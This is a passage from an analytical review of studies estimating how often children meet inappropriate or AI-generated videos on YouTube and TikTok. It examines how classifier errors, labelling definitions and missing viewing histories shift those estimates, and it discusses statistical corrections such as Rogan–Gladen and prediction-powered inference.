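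The risk was most clearly concentrated at the first hop in the Peppa Pig walks. By that hop, 2.3% of them had a hit, and the remaining nine hops added only 0.6 percentage points, or about 0.07 points per hop. Of the Elsa and Spiderman walks, 3.2% had a hit, with 1.3 points coming from the first hop. The later hops added about 0.2 points each, so for these walks a longer session did carry some extra risk.

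The "first hop" could mean either the search result that the program opened or the first recommendation beside it. An earlier version of the paper plotted the opened search result as hop zero, found most of the inappropriate videos there, and concluded that the problem emerged in users' search results. The published version refers only to the first hop and to the problem emerging early. If that hop was again the search result, then YouTube's search was responsible for most of the Peppa Pig hits, and fixing only the recommendations would not have prevented them.

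The hand labels also suggest that search was a large part of the problem. Annotators labelled 961 videos in the other child-related group, most of them drawn at random from the first 30 search results for the cartoon terms. They judged 47 disturbing and 21 restricted, about 7% in all. If the top ten results were equally bad, about 7% of walks from these terms should have started on an inappropriate video, yet only 1.3% were counted as reaching one at any point. Perhaps the top ten results were much cleaner than the next twenty, or perhaps the count left out the video opened from the search results. The classifier may also have missed many videos that people would have flagged, which would make the 1.3% too low.

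Another study in Yesilada and Lewandowsky's review mapped possible paths through YouTube's recommendations and found the most inappropriate content ten clicks away. This is compatible with random walks reaching inappropriate videos mostly in the early clicks, because a walk will very rarely take the one path that leads to a video that far away.

### Why the crawl predicts twice as many hits

The crawl and the walks used the same classifier on the same platform, so their results can be checked against each other. The crawl gives the hazard for the two-state chain. For the Elsagate-related group, the hazard is 5,951 / 923,270, or 0.645% per step, so the chance of reaching an inappropriate video within ten steps is 1 − (1 − 0.00645)¹⁰, or 6.3%. The same calculation gives 2.6% for the other child-related group.

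| Search terms | Predicted from the crawl | Observed in the walks |
|---|---|---|
| Elsagate-related | 6.3% | 3.5% (sanitised terms) |
| Other child-related | 2.6% | 1.3% |

The Elsagate comparison is loose because the starting points differ. The crawl started from the original terms, including rude words, and from channels people had complained about. The walks that produced the 3.5% figure started from the sanitised terms. Cleaner starting points should lead to fewer hits, which could explain the whole gap.

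It can't explain the second row, where the crawl and the walks used the same 83 terms. Chance isn't a good explanation either. Even if the correlation (ρ) between walks from the same term were 0.20, the margin of error for these 8,300 walks would be about ±1.1 percentage points, putting the upper end at 2.4%, still below the prediction.

The chain probably predicted too many hits partly because inappropriate videos are unevenly spread, which is also the likely reason it predicted too many hits on incel-related videos. For the Peppa Pig and the Elsa and Spiderman terms, the risk at later hops was well below the crawl's 0.64%.

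A random walk is more likely to reach videos that many other videos recommend, but the crawl's average gives every collected list of recommendations the same weight. If much-recommended videos had a smaller share of inappropriate recommendations than obscure ones, walks would reach inappropriate videos less often than the average predicts. In the popular group, only 0.18% of the recommendations beside appropriate videos were inappropriate, which would give 1.8% over ten hops. This is some evidence that much-recommended videos did have cleaner lists, but those 500 seeds were popular with everyone and may have little in common with the cartoons that toddlers' walks passed through.

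The timing may have mattered too. If the team ran the walks some months after the crawl, YouTube and the uploaders would have taken down some of the videos in between. But removals alone were too slow to halve the risk, since the share of the labelled disturbing videos that were offline rose only from 10.6% to 20.5% between January and May 2019.

The walks give the better estimate of exposure because they were not limited to the videos the team had collected. Using only the crawl would have doubled the estimated risk.

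### An earlier answer was 45%

In an earlier version of the same paper, with data up to January 2019, Papadamou and colleagues reported much higher rates. They used the same walking procedure with the 64 Elsagate terms and found at least one inappropriate video in 62% of walks from the 33 terms that contained inappropriate words, and in 45% of walks from the other 31. For Peppa Pig terms, the figure was 73%.

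The 31 clean terms of the earlier version are similar to the sanitised terms of the published one, but the result fell from 45% to 3.5%. This was mainly because the classifier changed, not because YouTube became that much safer in a few months. The first classifier was trained on 3,120 labelled videos, 49% of them inappropriate, and flagged 8.6% of the collection it was used on. The second was trained on the 4,797 described above, 28% of them inappropriate, and flagged about 1% or less of each group.

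The two classifiers have similar accuracies, 82.8% and 84.3%, but false alarms add up over a walk because it passes about ten videos, nearly all of them harmless. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless video in twenty, 40% of ten-hop walks would contain a "hit" even on a platform with no inappropriate videos. In the published version, the team reviewed all 338 videos flagged in the walks and judged 84.6% of them disturbing, so most of the remaining hits were real.

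By then the first figure had appeared in a 2019 Washington Post story, which the Daily Herald ran as *YouTube says it bans preteens from its site*. The story reported that children had a 45% chance of seeing at least one disturbing or otherwise inappropriate video within ten clips, often about an hour of viewing, and that typing "Peppa" led to at least one disturbing recommendation 70% of the time. It did not mention that software had labelled the videos on the walks, or that the searches came from a forum about disturbing videos. It quoted Jeremy Blackburn, a father of three who co-wrote the study, as saying "it's definitely happening more often than I'm comfortable with", which may well have been true at 3.5% too.

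### How later papers quote the 3.5%

The 3.5% figure is also quoted without the conditions under which it was measured, starting in the paper itself. In the introduction, Papadamou and colleagues describe it as a toddler's chance of reaching an inappropriate video after "a toddler-appropriate keyword search (e.g., Peppa Pig)". They do not explain there that the search terms behind the 3.5% came from Elsagate titles. The rate for the Peppa Pig group was 2.9%. Their conclusion describes a toddler "who starts by watching appropriate videos", but the program started by opening a random search result, and the procedure did not ensure that this video was appropriate.

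In their 2026 study of teenagers' accounts, Eltaher and colleagues cite the figure twice, once as the chance for "toddlers watching child-friendly videos on YouTube" and once as applying "even when starting with safe content". Both versions sound like a general fact about toddlers on YouTube today because they omit the search terms, the random clicking and the date. They also omit that the study that produced the figure found 1.3% for ordinary cartoon searches.

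The systematic review's passage on children omits the number and says only that children are likely to encounter disturbing content through recommendations from videos suitable for ages one to five. "Likely" is wrong for a ten-hop session, because more than 96% of the simulated walks reached no disturbing video.

Over many sessions, however, the word becomes more reasonable. If each session independently carried a 3.5% risk, a child would have a 75% chance of being led to at least one inappropriate video after about 39 sessions. At 1.3%, it would take 106 sessions, or under four months at one session a day. These figures are rough because a real child returns to the same few shows, and the risk may be much higher for some children than for others.

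Records of what children actually watched give a more direct answer. *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* cites a 2025 content analysis by Bonus and colleagues in which three quarters of the children had viewed at least one video with problematic content. This does not contradict the 3.5%, which is a share of sessions rather than of children. The content analysis also defined problematic content differently and covered whatever the children watched, however they found it.

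### Searches by school-age children

In *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children*, Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues (2024) studied searches popular with children aged about 6 to 11. Children this age often use YouTube but rarely watch videos labelled as made for kids. The researchers chose 12 search terms from lists of top searches and from research on children's viewing histories. The terms include the games *Minecraft*, *Roblox* and *Fortnite*, video makers such as MrBeast and PewDiePie, and general searches such as "memes" and "try not to laugh".

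In January 2022 a researcher worked through the 12 terms by hand, logged out and using a new laptop and router so that earlier browsing could not affect the results. For each term, the researcher opened the first video that was not an advertisement and let it play to the end. YouTube then showed a grid of 12 recommendations. The researcher saved a screenshot, picked one of the 12 with a random number generator, and repeated this until there were 20 screenshots for that term. This produced 240 screenshots with 2,880 thumbnails.

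Three trained students then coded the thumbnails without knowing which search or which point in a session they came from. They recorded whether each feature was absent, present in a mild or implied form, or clearly present. Three of the six features were kinds of problematic content:

| Content of the thumbnail | Mild or clear | Clear only |
|---|---|---|
| Creepy, bizarre or disturbing | 44.6% | 15.3% |
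| Violence, peril or pranks | 40.6% | 9.7% |
| Gender stereotypes, including sexualised bodies | 18.2% | 4.8% |

The other features were ways of attracting attention. Drama and intrigue appeared in 91.5% of thumbnails, bright or cluttered design in 79.1%, and displays of wealth or wish fulfilment in 44.7%.

The first column of the table uses broad definitions, so its percentages are less alarming than they sound. Skeletons and monsters counted as creepy and lava counted as peril, though all are ordinary parts of *Minecraft*, a game many parents are happy to let a nine-year-old play. The coders also counted a more disturbing image, a stuffed animal hanging from a noose. The "clear only" column is probably closer to what most parents would object to, though it too will contain some monsters. A thumbnail can belong to more than one category, so the percentages can't be added up.

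The results varied a lot by search. After a search for Flamingo, a video maker, 79.2% of thumbnails had creepy content and 60.4% had violence, peril or pranks. Gender stereotypes were most common after a search for *Roblox*, at 42.1% of thumbnails. But each search term had only one simulated session, and a different random choice of video early on could have changed the rest of that session considerably, so the ranking of the search terms deserves little weight.

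The recommendations mostly did not get worse as the sessions went on, although Radesky and colleagues had expected them to. Over the 20 screenshots, thumbnails became slightly brighter and more cluttered, and gender stereotypes became slightly less common. Creepy content, violence, drama and displays of wealth showed no significant trend. With only 12 walks, the researchers could have missed a modest increase, but they would probably have noticed a steep one. Like the early hits in the toddler walks, the lack of a clear worsening is evidence against gradual drift, at least for a viewer who clicks at random. Radesky and colleagues note that a child who kept choosing the scary thumbnails might have got more of them.

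Scimex's press summary, *Children are likely being recommended inappropriate videos on YouTube*, reverses one of the two trends. It says that gender stereotypes appeared to become more common with further engagement, but they were the only category that declined.

The paper also compares its results with the 3.5%, which it describes as the likelihood that inappropriate videos "appear in recommendation feeds". It suggests that the low number may reflect successful filtering of videos made for the youngest viewers. That may be so, but the two results measure different things. The 3.5% is the share of walks that landed on an inappropriate video, while the thumbnail percentages cover everything on the screen.

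Converting between how often inappropriate videos are shown and how often they are clicked makes the comparison fairer. If 9.7% of thumbnails clearly show violence, peril or pranks, someone who clicks ten at random has about a 64% chance of choosing at least one of them. In the toddler walks, the program picked one video from each list of ten, so inappropriate videos must have appeared on the screen much more often than it clicked on them. In the group of sessions where 3.5% included a click on an inappropriate video, about 30% would have displayed at least one if such videos were scattered evenly. Because they cluster together, the true share was probably lower.

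Even after the conversion, the gap between 64% and 3.5% is large. The searches for games and video makers probably led to rougher material than the cartoon searches, but some of the gap comes from different definitions of "inappropriate". Papadamou and colleagues would have labelled a mildly violent *Minecraft* video "irrelevant", and therefore counted it as appropriate.

### AI-generated videos

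By 2026 the concern about young children's recommendations had shifted to "AI slop". In the Brookings Institution's *Behind the Screen* (2026), the pediatrician Jenny Radesky described this as AI-generated videos, usually short and vertical, that catch the eye but are often meaningless. In one of her examples, a video of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm" shows a horse with two arms as well as four legs. In April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), more than 200 child advocacy groups and experts asked YouTube, in a letter organised by the advocacy group Fairplay, to ban such videos from its children's platform.

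The most widely repeated number comes from a New York Times investigation, Lajka's *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*. Reporters opened a private browser, watched a video from a popular children's channel such as CoComelon, "Bluey" or Ms. Rachel, and then spent 15 minutes scrolling through the Shorts that YouTube recommended. They repeated this at different times of day over several weeks and reviewed more than 1,000 videos.

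In one of those sessions, after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. This shows that a toddler's feed could have such a high share, but the article gives no average for the other sessions, so the typical share is unknown. The AI-generated clips were no more than about 30 seconds long. If the reporters watched every video for about that long, each session contained about 30 videos and the investigation had more than 30 sessions, so the 40% could be the highest of more than 30 results.

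Months later, at the Brookings event in July 2026, Rachel Franz of Fairplay said that 40% of the videos recommended after popular preschool shows like CoComelon contained AI-generated content. The figure came from one session after one video, but she presented it as a finding about preschool shows in general. The 3.5% figure had similarly been quoted without the search terms it was based on.

Franz also cited a figure of about 20% for new users, which comes from the video-editing firm Kapwing. dig.watch's *AI slop dominates YouTube recommendations for new users* reports Kapwing's finding that more than 20% of the videos recommended to new users were low-quality AI content. Kapwing also found that 278 of 15,000 top YouTube channels worldwide, just under 2%, consisted entirely of such videos. The 20% figure is more relevant to a feed, but it describes new users in general, and a new account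 that has just played a nursery rhyme may get quite different recommendations.

The 40% and 20% figures are both shares of videos shown. The exposure probability is of little use for something this common. At 20%, a session of ten videos would have about an 89% chance of containing at least one AI-generated video, and at 40% the chance would be more than 99%. The share itself, or the minutes a child spends watching such videos, is more informative.

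Whether an AI-generated video counts as inappropriate also depends on the definition. Most of the clips that the Times describes feature animals, letters and songs, with garbled text and extra limbs. Radesky objects that they capture a child's attention without any meaning, and the American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents to avoid AI-generated media for young children. Someone who follows that advice would count all of these videos as inappropriate. The definition that produced the 3.5% covers sex, violence, bad language and frightening scenes, so it would probably exclude most of them.

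Times reporters sent YouTube an AI video in which animals are chased and change colour after an injection. YouTube removed it for violating its child safety policies, but similar videos remained on the same channel, according to the Times. Papadamou and colleagues had already included frightening injections in the list of disturbing content they gave their annotators in 2018. YouTube also barred five channels that the reporters had asked about from earning advertising revenue and from appearing on YouTube Kids, and removed three realistic AI videos from the Kids app.

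Auditors can't rely on YouTube's labels to count AI-generated videos. YouTube requires creators to disclose AI use only when the result looks realistic, so animated children's videos need no label. The reporters found that creators often failed to disclose realistic videos too. They had to look for visual errors and then use AI-detection software, because some of the videos could fool a casual viewer. As AI tools improve, counts that rely on visual errors such as extra limbs will miss more of these videos.

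*Empire Amplifier* (2026) did base its sessions on how particular children use YouTube, but it studied whether YouTube steers children in Kyrgyzstan towards videos in Russian, a concern of the caregivers who took part. The children in the study found videos on the home page, by searching for things they liked, and by tapping on suggestions as they browsed. The audit used test accounts to examine each of these routes, and compared the recommendations for simulated children with those for simulated adults. It recorded the language of the videos, so it does not add to the estimates of inappropriate content. Auditors could use the same sessions to measure the share of AI-generated videos on each route by changing only what they record about each video.

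## How far do labelling errors move the estimate?

The toddler study's estimate fell from 45% of walks to 3.5% mainly because Papadamou and colleagues changed their classifier. Labels can change the estimate this much because inappropriate videos are rare. If one video in a hundred is inappropriate, there are 99 videos a classifier could wrongly flag for every one it could correctly flag.

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of inappropriate videos that it flags, and its specificity is the share of appropriate videos that it passes. For example, a hypothetical classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% labels two sets of 10,000 videos. One set is 28.1% inappropriate, like the videos that Papadamou's team labelled by hand, and the other is 1% inappropriate.

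| | 28.1% inappropriate | 1% inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate videos flagged | 2,529 of 2,810 | 90 of 100 |
| Appropriate videos flagged | 360 of 7,190 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Share of all videos flagged | 28.9% | 5.9% |
| Precision | 88% | 15% |

Precision, the share of flagged videos that really are inappropriate, falls sharply in the second set even though the classifier is the same. The flagged share there is almost six times the true rate. Accuracy, the share of all videos labelled correctly, does not reflect this drop, since it is about 94% in the first set and 95% in the second. A program that labelled every video appropriate would be 99% accurate on the second set.

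Pinterest's engineers face this problem when they measure how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) considers a rule that is broken in 0.1% of views. If the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless views, about half of all flags are false. Missing a tenth of the real violations would lower the estimate by only a tenth, so the engineers tune their labeller mainly to avoid false alarms.

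### Correcting the flagged share

If an auditor knows both error rates, the flagged share can be turned back into a true rate. Flags come from inappropriate videos that the classifier catches and appropriate ones that it flags by mistake, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

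This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which is about estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the second invented set, the correction gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 1%, the correct rate.

The correction works here because the error rates are exact. If the auditor assumed a specificity of 96%, the same flags would give an estimate of 2.2%. At 94%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. The estimate is negative whenever the flagged share is smaller than the false-alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. To measure a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point, an auditor would have to hand-label about 1,800 appropriate videos.

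Margins of error get much wider when they account for labelling errors. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reanalyses a Santa Clara disease survey in which 1.5% of people tested positive. The 95% interval was 1.11% to 1.97% when it counted only sampling error, but a standard method that allowed for errors in the test gave 0.20% to 3.50%.

The denominator of the correction, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags appropriate and inappropriate videos equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such errors can reverse a comparison. In one test, a language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions, and was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for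 the other. When Fiedler applied a single set of error rates to both, the corrected result favoured the weaker model, with an interval that excluded a tie. An audit comparing children's accounts with adults' could go wrong in the same way if the inappropriate videos shown to children were harder to recognise than those shown to adults.

### Why the toddler classifier's test scores do not carry over

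Papadamou and colleagues report an accuracy of 84.3%, a precision of 82.1% and a recall (sensitivity) of 89.0% on their hand-labelled videos. These figures are consistent if precision and recall are averages over the two labels. The classifier would then have flagged nearly every inappropriate video in the labelled set and about 22% of the appropriate ones. If precision and recall described only the inappropriate videos, the accuracy would have to be about 91%.

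A classifier with the labelled set's false-alarm rate should have flagged at least a fifth of the crawl, but it flagged only 1.05% of the Elsagate-related videos. Putting the labelled set's error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an impossible true rate of roughly −27%, so the error rates in the crawl must have been very different.

One likely reason is that the labelled set was unusually hard. About half of it came from the Elsagate-related group, where harmless and disturbing videos are hard to tell apart. Much of the crawl was probably easier to recognise as harmless. The team may also have required a higher score before flagging a video in the crawl, which would have reduced false alarms but increased misses. Either way, the 84.3% is weak evidence of how well the classifier worked on the walks.

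### Recalculating the toddler result

The team's hand checks of videos from the walks are more useful. The team found that 286 of the 338 flagged videos were disturbing. It also sampled 300 of the 176,619 videos that the classifier had labelled appropriate, and judged 1.6% of the sample disturbing, which is presumably five videos.

Papadamou and colleagues present this as reassuring, writing that "only 1.6%" of the passed videos were disturbing. But 1.6% of 176,619 is about 2,800 videos, ten times as many as the classifier found. The study does not carry this calculation through to its headline result. Doing so changes the result considerably:

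| | Classifier's flags | With both hand checks |
|---|---|---|
| Videos counted | 338 | about 3,100 |
| Share of videos on the walks | 0.19% | 1.8% |
| Ten-hop walks with a hit, if hits were spread evenly | 1.9% | 16% |

By this estimate, about one walk in six contained a disturbing video. The classifier's specificity on the walks was about 99.97%, but its sensitivity was only about 9%, so it apparently missed ten out of eleven disturbing videos. Pinterest's rule that false alarms matter most depends on the labeller catching most violations, so it probably doesn't apply here.

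The estimate of one in six is very uncertain because it depends on about five missed videos in a sample of 300 passed ones. The true miss rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 4%, which puts the share of walks with a disturbing video between 7% and 33%. If the team had checked 3,000 passed videos and found the same 1.6% miss rate, the range for that share would have been about 12% to 20%.

The calculation also assumes that a disturbing video is equally likely at every step of every walk. Disturbing videos probably cluster, which would concentrate them in fewer walks. If they always came in threes, only about 6% of walks would contain any. The 300 checked videos came from walks of all kinds, including those that began with the original Elsagate search terms, which include rude words. More of the missed videos may have come from those walks than from the cartoon walks, so the 1.3% for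 ordinary cartoon searches can't simply be multiplied by eight or nine.

The calculation also treats the 176,619 as visits rather than unique videos. This is probably right, because adding the 338 gives 176,957, just under the 177,000 visits that 177 search terms would produce with 100 ten-video walks each. The original Elsagate and cartoon lists had 147 terms between them, which would leave 30 for the sanitised list. That is plausible if deleting words made many of its terms identical.

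Reviewer error also matters at these rates. A reviewer who wrongly labelled one in a hundred harmless videos as disturbing would account for about three of the five. On the other hand, the check counted only disturbing videos, so any "restricted" ones among the passed videos would add to the total.

The 3.5% estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Annotators judged about 7% of the videos from the cartoon searches inappropriate, which also suggests that the estimate is low, but a sample of 300 is too small to give a reliable replacement.

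### Language models as labellers

The toddler classifier did not use the video footage as input. Multimodal language models can process images, sound or video as well as text. Saffari and Pierri used one to label their TikTok sample for about $50.

They first tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL-32B, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large 3 on 300 videos, 100 each from accounts set up in France, Italy and Sweden. For each country, two native speakers labelled the videos separately and then settled their disagreements together. Gemini came closest to their labels, with κ = 0.42, when it received eight still frames along with the caption and a transcript. Of the 290 videos it labelled, it flagged 52 of the 100 harmful ones and 24 of the 190 harmless ones. With text alone, its κ was 0.17.

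Stronger models have since replaced all four, so a new audit would probably do better. But the human labels limit how much improvement anyone could measure, because the annotators agreed at only κ = 0.54 before settling their differences.

Gemini also labelled the full videos, at about twice the cost, and this time κ was 0.38. On the main sample, the full-video labels gave harm rates 3 to 12 percentage points higher than the frames did, depending on the country and age of the accounts. The 300-video test suggests that some of the extra flags were correct and others were false. With full video, Gemini caught more of the harmful videos (58%, against 52%), but its precision was lower (59%, against 68%). Gemini received the caption only with the frames, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using full video. Determining which version was closer to the truth would require hand labels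 from the main sample.

Google's safety filter blocked about 1.1% of the main sample, so those videos received no label. Saffari and Pierri could trace 23 of the 64 blocks in the frames version to a search for a particular kind of harm. The filter blocked 4.8% of the videos from searches for nudity, 2.6% of those from searches for sexually suggestive content, and almost none from searches for gambling. The missing labels were therefore concentrated among the most explicit videos.

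Counting every unlabelled video as harmful, or every one as harmless, changed the main rates by at most three percentage points. That is tolerable when the model flags a quarter or more of the videos. But the classifier flagged only 0.19% of videos in the toddler walks, so a refusal rate of 1.1% there would have been larger than the flagged rate itself.

Saffari and Pierri also tried correcting each country's rate by multiplying it by the model's precision divided by its sensitivity. This ratio equals the number of videos that people called harmful divided by the number that the model flagged. It was 1.50 for France, 1.34 for Italy and 1.21 for Sweden. After the correction, Italy still had the highest rates for accounts aged 13, 16 and 19, but for accounts aged 40, France's rate was higher, at about 49% compared with Italy's 38%.

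The French multiplier is based on very little data. The published percentages imply that people judged 18 of the French test videos harmful, and that the model flagged six of those and six harmless ones. Multiplying also assumes that the ratio between human and machine counts stays the same as harm becomes more common. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes instead that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With the same French labels, it would put the 40-year-olds' rate above 90%, while the multiplier gives 49%. Such a large gap between two standard corrections means the sample is too small, or too unlike the main data, to support either.

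*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* tested its labellers on 100 videos, 41 of which people had judged harmful. Precision was 59% for GPT-4o, which read only the descriptions, and 58% for VideoLLaMA3, which had the videos. Flagging at random would have achieved 41%. Half the test videos came from searches for harm-related words, where harmful videos are much more common than in an ordinary feed. If GPT-4o's error rates were the same in a feed with 5% harmful videos, its precision there would be about 10%. The study's estimates for passive scrolling use GPT-4o's labels, so most of the videos counted as harmful could be false alarms.

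The three annotators in that study agreed 87.3% of the time, with a κ of 0.45. With 41 harmful videos in 100, that level of agreement should give a κ of about 0.74, so the published figures probably describe something other than the final labels, perhaps the individual categories of harm. κ can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare, because annotators who almost always answer "harmless" will usually agree by chance.

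### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

Auditors don't have to choose between a few careful labels and many doubtful ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine them by measuring the machine's average error on a small random sample and subtracting it from the machine's result for the full set:

corrected rate = machine rate in full set − (machine rate in sample − human rate in sample).

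Suppose a model labels 100,000 videos and flags 2.4% as inappropriate. People then label 2,000 of the 100,000, chosen at random. In this sample, the model flags 50 videos (2.5%), while people call 40 inappropriate (2.0%). The model's rate in the sample is 0.5 percentage points too high, so we subtract 0.5 from 2.4% to get a corrected rate of 1.9%.

If 34 of the model's 50 flags are right, it has made 16 false alarms and six misses in the sample, or 22 errors in total. The margin of error is then about ±0.47 percentage points, compared with ±0.61 from the 2,000 human labels alone. Without the model, people would have to label about 3,400 videos to reach the smaller margin.

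Adding a classifier's labels to a random sample labelled by people doesn't make the estimate more precise when the classifier's errors are about as numerous as the videos it is supposed to find. This was roughly the case in the toddler walks, where the classifier's misses alone made up about nine tenths of the disturbing videos, so its labels would have added hardly any precision.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for yes-or-no labels, prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction. It subtracts an error instead of dividing by J, so a weak labeller reduces its precision less. A tuned version gives the machine labels less weight when they are poor, and in large samples no other method that uses the same labels can be more precise.

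The method requires no assumptions about the kinds of errors the model makes, but its basic form does require a random sample of the videos being audited. Papadamou's 4,797 labelled videos would not qualify, because the team chose many of them for being suspicious. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues draw their validation videos by the same procedure as the main sample.

A purely random sample wastes labellers' time when the target is rare, because most of the videos are harmless. Pinterest instead samples suspicious content more often and gives each such item correspondingly less weight in the estimate. Across three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times. An outside auditor could do something similar by hand-labelling every flagged video and a large random sample of the rest. The toddler team's two checks had this design but included too few unflagged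 videos.

The corrections above apply to a harm rate. To correct an exposure probability, auditors should sample whole walks and have people label every video in them. They can then compare the number of walks in which people found an inappropriate video with the number in which the machine did. For 500 ten-video walks, this means labelling 5,000 videos, but auditors no longer have to assume that the machine's misses are spread evenly.

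### When labellers disagree about the definition

Better statistics can't determine what the human labels should be. When specialists at Pinterest recheck the labeller's false alarms, they typically find content that is borderline rather than plainly harmless. Audits for children have even more borderline cases, because adults have to judge what would upset or harm someone much younger.

The undergraduates who helped label videos for the toddler study were aged 20 to 24 and had no special training. They had to decide, for example, when a cartoon fight becomes too violent. Image-recognition software had marked some thumbnails from the ordinary cartoon searches as violent, but the annotators judged all of those videos suitable. Papadamou and colleagues rechecked some of the thumbnails, found mild cartoon violence, such as Tom hitting Jerry, and agreed with the annotators. A parent whose two-year-old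 copies what he sees might consider the same videos unsuitable.

Parodies are even harder to label, because the label depends on who the annotator thinks the video is for. Annotators should label a Peppa Pig parody with PG-13 jokes "disturbing" if they think it targets toddlers, but "irrelevant", which counts as appropriate, if they think it targets adults.

In *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms*, Xue, Nishimine and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,492 short videos recommended to test accounts posing as 8- and 16-year-olds on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Human coders had marked whether each video was "problematic", meaning unsuitable for under-13s by film-rating standards, or "mentally distressing", meaning anything that might make a child anxious or invite comparison with other people. The second label included make-up influencers, luxury lifestyles and videos meant to raise awareness of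 mental health, as well as true crime and frightening animals. Xue and colleagues do not argue that platforms should remove all such videos, many of which are fine for adults.

The rule for combining the coders' answers also mattered, because a video counted as problematic or distressing if even one coder marked it. Under this rule, 39% of the 1,676 videos whose captions the study analysed were problematic and 50% were distressing. In the full set, the average scores, which reflect how many of a video's coders marked it, were only 0.16 and 0.17, so requiring a majority would probably have given far lower percentages. Counting a single mark is defensible if the aim is to miss nothing, but it means one coder's mistake is enough to mislabel a video.

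Using platform rules to define harm changes the estimate again. Saffari and Pierri used 13 categories based on TikTok's guidelines. Some cover content that TikTok bans for everyone, such as hate speech, and others cover content it restricts only for minors, such as gambling and sexually suggestive videos. A single "harmful" label combines the two. On the Italian accounts aged 19, the model flagged 48.6% of the videos shown during passive scrolling, but 45.9 percentage points of that total were for content that TikTok allows adults to see. Showing the same videos to a 13-year-old would count as a failure of age protection.

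Reporting the two groups separately, as Saffari and Pierri also do, makes the result easier to interpret but depends on the model assigning the right category. Of the 52 test videos that both the model and the annotators labelled harmful, the main categories matched for only 15. Many of the mismatches were between similar categories. Confusing nudity with sexually suggestive content doesn't affect the split, since both are restricted only for minors, but confusing a dangerous challenge with shocking content moves a video from one group to the other.

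## What is missed when recommendations are collected without a viewing history?

Papadamou and colleagues ran their toddler walks without logging in. Even if every video were labeled correctly, the results would show what YouTube recommends to a viewer with no history on the site. Most children who use YouTube regularly have a history, and YouTube normally uses it to choose their videos.

### What YouTube returns to a viewer without a past

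Auditors used to collect aggregate recommendations by requesting a video's related videos from YouTube's API, or by opening the video in a logged-out browser and copying the list beside it. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer, 2024) describes the API's suggestions as based on how similar the videos are and how viewers in general respond to them.

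*It is just a flu* (2020), an audit of pseudoscientific videos, found no statistically significant difference between the API's results and those of a browser without a profile.

Auditors who want the list of recommendations beside a video now have to collect it from the page in a browser. Google announced on 12 June 2023 that the API would stop supporting requests for related videos, and ended support on 7 August. Its published list of changes, which runs to late August 2026, has no entry restoring the feature. The API can still be used for searches.

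A logged-out browser soon builds up a viewing history, because YouTube can use cookies, small files stored in the browser, to connect the videos watched there. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* relied on cookies to train its 100,000 test accounts, none of which was logged in to Google. In a ten-hop session, the last list of recommendations may therefore reflect the earlier videos as well as the current one. One session can also affect the next unless the auditor starts each in a fresh browser.

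It is unclear how much viewing it takes to change the recommendations. *Empire Amplifier* cites earlier work that found strong effects after three videos, while Lahsaini and colleagues cite a minimum of 22. A child could watch more than 22 videos within days.

### Different videos, but not always more harmful ones

Several audits before 2025 compared viewers with different histories, or viewers with and without a history. They tested older versions of YouTube and covered adult subjects such as politics and religion, so their percentages can't be applied to children today. But they show that a history can change which videos appear without changing how many of them are harmful.

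Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, made the comparison on real people's computers. They recruited 99 adults in the United States, who ran a browser extension for nine days. The extension opened each of 45 videos about the 2020 presidential election in two windows at once, one logged in to the volunteer's own account and the other incognito, which does not use the account's history. In both windows, it then followed the "up next" recommendation five times.

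The two trails were highly dissimilar, but the amount of election misinformation in them did not differ significantly (p = 0.53). Part of the dissimilarity arises because a different first recommendation makes every later one start from a different video. Whole trails can therefore diverge even if the history changes each list only a little.

The lack of a difference in misinformation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Juneja and colleagues scored a video +1 if it supported false claims about the election, −1 if it opposed them and 0 otherwise, then took a weighted average for the trail. If a volunteer's history led to more supporting videos and more opposing ones, the score could stay the same. Only 431 of the roughly 47,000 videos that the extension collected supported false claims, which also makes a modest difference hard to detect.

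Results differed between groups of volunteers. On trails that began with a video supporting false claims, 1.8% of independents' steps led from one such video to another, compared with 0.4% of Democrats' steps. Comparing logged-in and incognito windows across all volunteers averages over differences like this.

Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2022), in *Deradicalizing YouTube*, found that a larger share of recommendations were harmful when accounts had a viewing history. They studied Arabic videos that promote hatred of religious groups. In September 2019 they used the API to collect the top four recommendations for each of 3,000 videos, and their classifier labelled 20.8% of the recommended videos hateful. They then created eight Google accounts and spent nine weeks watching radical or moderate clerics on them, 4.5 hours per account. Of the 4,000 recommendations these accounts received, 30.5% were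 hateful. Albadi and colleagues conclude that personalisation raises the risk by 46%.

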